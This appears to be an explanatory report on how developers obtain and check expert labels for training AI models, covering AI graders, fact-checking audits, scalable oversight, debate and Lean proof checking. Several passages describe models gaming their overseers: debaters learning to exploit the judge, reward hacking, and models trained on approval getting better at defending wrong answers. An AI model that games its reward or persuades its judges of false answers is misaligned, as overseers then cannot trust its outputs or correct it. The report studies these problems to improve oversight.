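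Some items need an expert even when a computer can check the final answer. Yasunaga and colleagues had experts read the reasoning behind models' correct answers to college-level and mathematical questions, and discarded about 40% of the samples because the experts found flaws in the reasoning. An automatic check of the final answer would have accepted all of them. If each expert check had taken 15 minutes, discarding these samples would have raised the cost of expert time per usable sample from $62.50 to about $104.

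### Training a grader on a few hundred expert scores

A developer can also have experts score a small sample and train an AI grader to score the rest. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this to build *MedGUIDE*, a test of whether models follow cancer treatment guidelines. They used AI models to turn 55 decision trees from US guidelines into 16,000 multiple-choice questions about invented patients. Many of the questions were likely to be poor, and reading them all would have taken experts too long.

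Six experts gave 500 randomly chosen questions a score from 1 to 5 on each of five clinical criteria, such as whether the case was plausible and whether the official answer was accurate. The researchers trained a reward model on these scores and used it to score the other 15,500 questions. Four general-purpose AI models scored the questions for clarity, consistency and other general qualities. To pass, a question had to score above 2 on every criterion and above 3 on average, and 7,747 did.

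At the rates in the budget above, expert scores would cost about $31,000 for 500 questions and $1 million for all 16,000. The saving is large, but it depends on whether the grader has learned to recognise clinical faults. Four people reviewed 500 of the ratings for general quality and agreed with more than 96% of them. That check is weak evidence that the clinical scores are accurate, because a clear and consistent question can still recommend the wrong treatment.

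A small expert sample may also contain no examples of a rare fault for the grader to learn from. If a fault affects one question in 500, a random sample of 500 has a 37% chance of including none. And when only one expert scores an item, the grader cannot distinguish that expert's mistakes from sound judgements.

Experts can instead spend their time building tasks that come with automatic checks. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese feature on data suppliers, demand has moved from simple labels towards tasks, simulated workplaces and programs that verify the result. A model can attempt such a task thousands of times without more work from the experts. Automatic checks work for a spreadsheet that must balance, but rarely for medical advice.

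### Testing a grader against experts

Before relying on an AI grader, a developer can compare its verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same answers. *MeditronFO*, a project to build open medical models, tested its grader, Gemma-4-31B, on the HealthBench cases that physicians had labelled. The measure of agreement was the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "criterion met" and one for "not met". The grader scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, while individual physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues' labels on the same measure.

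By this measure, the grader agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another. But the measure combines all the criteria, so a grader can do well on common ones and still miss the few errors that could hurt someone. Suppose 1,000 answers include ten with a dangerous error. A grader that approves every answer agrees with a perfect expert 99% of the time. A grader that catches all ten errors but also rejects 20 safe answers agrees only 98% of the time, so a developer who chose by agreement would pick the first grader, even though it misses every dangerous error.

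Averaging the F1 scores of the two verdicts reduces this problem, because the rarer verdict then counts as much as the common one. But the problem remains here, because a response gets the same "not met" verdict for giving a fatal dose as for leaving out a courtesy.

*MeditronFO* also has more direct evidence. A clinician audited 60 of the AI-written items in an early version of its training data. Two AI judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the Gemma-4-31B grader that had matched the physicians, assessed the same items.

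| Problem found by the clinician | Items | Also found by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Also found by Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Hallucination | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Finding three of only six errors is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%, and a single clinician may have been wrong about some items. Even so, the results don't support the idea that a grader with good average agreement will catch most serious errors.

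The judges were more useful for choosing which items the clinician should read. The clinician rejected ten of the 60 items. Gemini gave a low score on at least one criterion to nine of those ten and to 17 of the 50 acceptable items. A clinician who read only these 26 items, less than half of the total, would have found nine of the ten bad ones. With Gemma's scores, the clinician would have read 19 items and found eight of the ten.

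Safety is especially hard to test because experts often disagree about it. In another part of *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B compared pairs of answers to difficult cases that clinicians had written. Its agreement with clinicians, measured by kappa, was between 0.57 and 0.61 on criteria such as clinical soundness but only 0.31 on safety. Clinicians' agreement with one another on safety was also 0.31. A grader can therefore agree with experts on safety as well as they agree with one another and still be unreliable.

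A more capable model is not always a better grader. On the 576 pairs where every clinician gave the same overall verdict, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.59 for the much smaller Gemma. Graders also need testing on the kind of answer they will judge. Only three of the 1,325 pairs reviewed by more than one clinician included an answer from a MeditronFO model, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well Gemma grades those models.

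To show that a grader catches at least 95% of dangerous errors, a developer needs about 59 examples, and the grader has to catch every one. If one answer in 100 contains such an error, experts would have to read about 5,900 answers to find 59, at a cost of nearly $370,000. Planting the errors, as Farrow and colleagues did, would cost about $3,700 if an expert can plant one in 15 minutes. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes, particularly after training has pushed the model toward errors its grader misses.

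### When paid experts cut corners

All these methods depend on experts doing the work themselves. Paying by the task gives them a reason to have an AI model do it instead. A lawyer who earns $60 for a three-hour task makes $20 an hour. If a chatbot drafts the answer and the lawyer spends half an hour tidying it up, the rate is $120 an hour. The developer then pays for an expert's judgement but mostly gets another model's output, including any errors the lawyer missed. If the model being trained makes the same errors, the labels will reinforce them.

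虎嗅网 reports that industry insiders claim some experts lend their names to AI-generated data, but it gives no figure for how common this is. A credential check would not detect the practice, because the experts' credentials are real.

False credentials are a separate problem, and paying contractors per label makes it worse. Suppose one contractor in ten is an impostor who is right 65% of the time, while the others are right 90% of the time. If everyone produces the same number of labels, overall accuracy is 87.5%. If the impostors work three times as fast, they produce a quarter of the labels, and accuracy falls to about 84%.

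Questions with known answers catch many impostors. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, about 96% of genuine experts and 12% of impostors would pass. But the test costs $1,250 per person at the budgeted rates, so testing four experts would use half of the $10,000. An impostor with a good chatbot could pass unless the test includes questions that current models get wrong. For free-text work, a developer can ask experts to cite evidence for each correction and have a second expert check a random sample.

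Paying by the hour removes the reward for rushing but makes it harder to know whether people are working. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature about people who do this work, Mercor required one contractor to accept a background check and install monitoring software. Such software can show that someone was at the keyboard, but not that they checked a claim. The contractor, a former journalist called Katya in the feature, spent hours on each task, writing questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Other workers reviewed the results.

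Unpredictable work can also lower the quality of labels. Mercor's client cancelled Katya's project without warning a few days after she began. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Afraid of losing this job too, she worked until she had to sleep. One person's account cannot show how common such conditions are, but tired, rushed people are likely to make more mistakes when labeling.

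Platforms often deal with poor work by refusing to pay for it. Novaknown reports that the terms of both Siriser and Xpert let the platform decide whether a submission is acceptable and withhold payment if it is not. The terms do not show how often this happens. The threat discourages careless work, but it also gives experts a reason to write what they expect the reviewer to accept. An expert who knows the standard answer is out of date could go unpaid for correcting it.

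虎嗅网 reports that AI developers now test a supplier's data by training models with and without it, and that some have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be very poor. These tests can expose a worthless batch, but a few labels with wrong doses among thousands of good ones would hardly change a model's average score. An expert still needs time to check the labels and find those errors.

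## What happens when experts cannot check the answer?

When experts cannot check an answer from their own knowledge, they can still judge evidence an AI model finds for them. Judging this evidence usually makes them more accurate, but also leads them to accept some false answers they would otherwise have rejected.

OpenAI asked physicians to improve AI models' answers to HealthBench conversations. By HealthBench's scoring, the physicians improved the answers of models from 2024 but not those of models from April 2025. Their rewrites of the newer answers would therefore have been of little use as training examples, at least for raising that score.

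The result is weaker evidence about how well physicians judge answers than about how well they write them. HealthBench mostly rewards what an answer includes, so a physician might have gained nothing by deleting a false sentence and could have lost points by cutting padding. A physician who cannot write a fuller answer than the model may still recognise a wrong dose in the model's answer.

Experts may not notice that they are reading a model's work. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) reports a test in which five physicians read pairs of written diagnoses, one by an AI system called CaBot and one by the doctor who had discussed the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physicians identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 attempts, which is worse than guessing. They also rated CaBot's text higher on every measure, including the accuracy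 of its citations. These ratings reflect how convincing the physicians found each text, which doesn't establish that the diagnosis was correct.

### Ruling on evidence instead of labelling alone

Some AI systems write deep research reports, which are long reviews of the scientific literature. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well specialists check these claims. They recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions on topics they had published on, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking.

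The students labelled 621 claims from 15 reports, including 143 known-answer claims that the researchers had hidden among the rest. For 120 of these, the researchers had planted an error in a sentence from a report, for instance by swapping the papers credited with two findings about antibiotic resistance. The other 23 were narrow claims that matched their cited sources. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they still labelled only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly.

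Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure they call Audit-then-Score.

1. An AI fact-checker searches the literature and gives its own verdict on each claim.
2. If its verdict differs from the current label, it has to submit its evidence and reasoning.
3. The expert compares this with the case for the current label and decides whether to change it.
4. The next round starts from the revised labels and uses a stronger fact-checker.

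| Round | Known-answer claims labelled correctly | Claims that needed expert work | Share of total expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Ruling on a dispute is easier than labelling because the expert no longer has to find the evidence. A student working alone would have to suspect the sentence, find both papers and read enough of each to notice that they had been swapped. With the relevant passages side by side, the student only has to check which paper reports which finding. Judging by the figures in the table, a ruling in the third audit took about 30% as long as an unaided label, though this may be partly because the students knew the claims well by then.

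The students did not simply defer to the fact-checker. Converted from percentages into numbers of claims, the results of the first audit were:

| Before the audit | Claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the fact-checker right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the expert right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The fact-checker alone was right about 104 claims and the students alone about 87, but the audited labels were right about 115. The procedure's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that an error stays when the expert and the fact-checker make the same mistake, because there is no dispute to rule on.

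### How far to trust the 90.9%

A student who called every known-answer claim false would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 were false, so the final score is less impressive than it looks. The first score is still worrying, since the students must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors to score that low. But the set had only 23 true claims, so neither score is good evidence of how often experts reject true claims.

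Planted errors may also be easier for an AI fact-checker to catch than errors the report-writing systems make themselves, because it can expose many planted errors by comparing a sentence with its source. The experts judged 27% of the claims without planted errors unsupported, but those claims had no independent answer key.

The sample was small, with only five students and fifteen reports, three per student. Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the reports to check whether the result depended on a few of them, and the gain from the last audit held up. Resampling cannot show whether five other specialists would have done as well.

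The students also saw the same claims in every round, and no comparison group rechecked its labels without the fact-checker. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reviewing the claims again. A developer would need such a group to measure how much the evidence contributes.

Finally, the fact-checker talked the students out of a correct label in four of the 23 cases where only the students had been right. The study's design probably helped keep this rate low, because the students knew that the fact-checker made mistakes but not how many. The fact-checkers were also trying to find the truth. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training on human approval made models better at defending wrong answers, and a fact-checker trained to win disputes could develop the same skill.

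### When a citation supports the wrong answer

Apparent evidence misled experts more often in a dermatology study. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

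Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. When CORA disagreed with them, their response depended heavily on the citations.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

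The second row involves few cases. The researchers also did not assign citations at random, so an answer that seemed well supported may have been more plausible in other ways too. Relying on the citations was reasonable on average, although the physicians were wrong to treat apparent support as proof. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians judging a question saw support for its answer, and 66% of the time when they did not.

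The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. Its help made the physicians more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying every answer. This is a problem for a developer who wants experts to supervise a model, because the physicians' final answers, used as labels, would have marked some of CORA's correct answers as wrong.

### Judges who know less than the model

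Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise a model that can answer questions its judges can't. To test a method, researchers choose questions that experts can answer and ask non-experts to answer them with a model's help. They then use the experts' answers to check whether the non-experts relied on the model at the right times.

In an early test of this kind in 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model did better than either unaided people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who continued past one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may instead have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and copying the model's when they didn't, which works only while people know things the model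 doesn't.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 192 people answered two-option questions on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model, but the model was right 75% of the time. Showing people the model's arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not help overall.

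In a second experiment, participants became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were false. Both experiments used models from 2023. Newer models know more, so a non-expert would probably have even less to add.

### Debate between two models

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. The judge doesn't need to know the subject if each model can expose the other's false claims. The method fails if a skilled debater can make a false answer sound as convincing as a true one.

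Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is right half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the early results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. A 2023 study found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, debates between strong models also helped weaker judges with this kind of hidden text, and helped more when researchers made the debaters more persuasive. More capable consultants made judges less accurate. Another 2024 study found that without a hidden text, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

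In their experiments, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as "mirror life". Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were members of the public, and about half started with a false belief about the subject.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The judges therefore learned something from the debates, but 57.6% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A developer could not use such judgements as reliable labels for individual claims. Weighting and combining several judges' votes raised accuracy to 65.3%.

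Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The pattern reversed when the judges were more varied.

Recent work also uses debate to produce training rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak judge scores a stronger model's answer after reading a critic's argument about it. According to Carro and colleagues, another 2026 study found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly. In a third study, debate training raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

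These methods may not be enough for stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, including debate. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the model, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success, but this chance fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

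An AI assistant can show a judge its evidence without its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini model. Paid raters and an AI fact-checker each judged whether the sentences were accurate. The fact-checker judged every sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of verdicts that matched.

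The fact-checker was more accurate than the raters overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority of raters. So the researchers let the raters decide those sentences and used the fact-checker's verdict for the rest.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
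| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| Fact-checker, with raters deciding when it is unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters seeing the fact-checker's evidence | 91.3% |

Here people did improve on the AI, because they judged only the sentences where it was weak. The measured gain may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. The answers treated as correct came from other human raters, so the experiment could not detect a mistake that those raters shared with the fact-checker.

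The researchers tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. Only search results with selected quotations made the raters significantly more accurate overall. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Showing the raters opposing arguments, as in a short debate, made no clear difference either way.

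Even the best kind of help, showing raters the evidence, stopped improving their accuracy on the uncertain sentences as they gained experience. In a later round, they were right 82.7% of the time without help, and showing them the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Developers would need to keep testing whether their help still improves accuracy. These were ordinary paid raters, and help might stop working sooner for specialists.

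The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study saw CORA's answer together with its citations, which may be one reason they gave up so many correct answers. A developer could show the passages first and reveal the answer only after the expert has decided. None of these studies tested that approach with physicians.

### When software can check the proof

In mathematics, software can do much of the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

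Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates the problem using Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. A careless translation says "natural numbers" instead, which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because $a$, $b$ and $c$ could all be zero. Lean would accept it as a statement but would never accept a proof of it. A mistranslation that is true is more dangerous, because Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

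The computer can have far more to check than the human reader. The statement of Fermat's theorem fits on two lines, while Anthropic's formal proof of it runs to 13 million lines. Other statements take much longer to read. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Readers also have to check which result the code covers. Of about 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

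### What a proof left for cryptographers to judge

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. An internal version of its model Claude had found the results, and Lean had checked the proofs. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

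The proofs settled whether the theorems were true, but people who use encryption needed to know whether their data was at risk. A panel of cryptographers answered that question the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic had sent the results to several of the panel's members two weeks earlier.

The attack applies to lattices built from a number of structured components. If that number stays fixed and each component has size $n$, the attack takes about

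$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

steps, which grows much more slowly than an exponential such as $2^n$. If the exponent were exactly $\log_2 n$, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 would raise the cost from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{81}$. The cost of an attack that takes $2^n$ steps would rise from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$.

The formula describes what happens as $n$ grows, but the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep $n$ at 256 and gain strength by adding components. The real exponent is far larger than in this example. The panel estimated that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level they can support.

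The panel also expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improvements would threaten systems in use. Lean cannot check forecasts like this. The panel used AI models to help estimate the attack's cost, so even this expert judgement depended partly on AI.

### Fields without a proof checker

Doctors and lawyers have no proof checker like Lean. Nobody can deduce from a set of rules that a drug is safe for a particular patient, because the answer depends on trials, the patient's history and facts the patient may not have mentioned. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) suggests that a method used mainly in fields with proof checkers might be extended to clinical reasoning. In the paper's own evaluation, only one physician judged each of the 888 chatbot answers.

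Some legal questions are easier to check because the evidence is in a file. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for US courts that review cases in which the defendant never responded. It compares the documents with a list of legal requirements and cites the passages behind each recommendation. For requirements that involve a lot of searching, it reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%. A reviewer can open the cited page to see whether a document is there, but a citation is much less help in judging whether a contract term is reasonable.

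Medical claims often depend on evidence that nobody has collected yet. The fact-checkers in *DeepFact* could consult only published work, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and could not run an experiment to settle a dispute. If a doctor had used the same procedure in March 2020 to decide whether COVID-19 was airborne, the WHO's statement that it was not would probably have looked like the stronger evidence.
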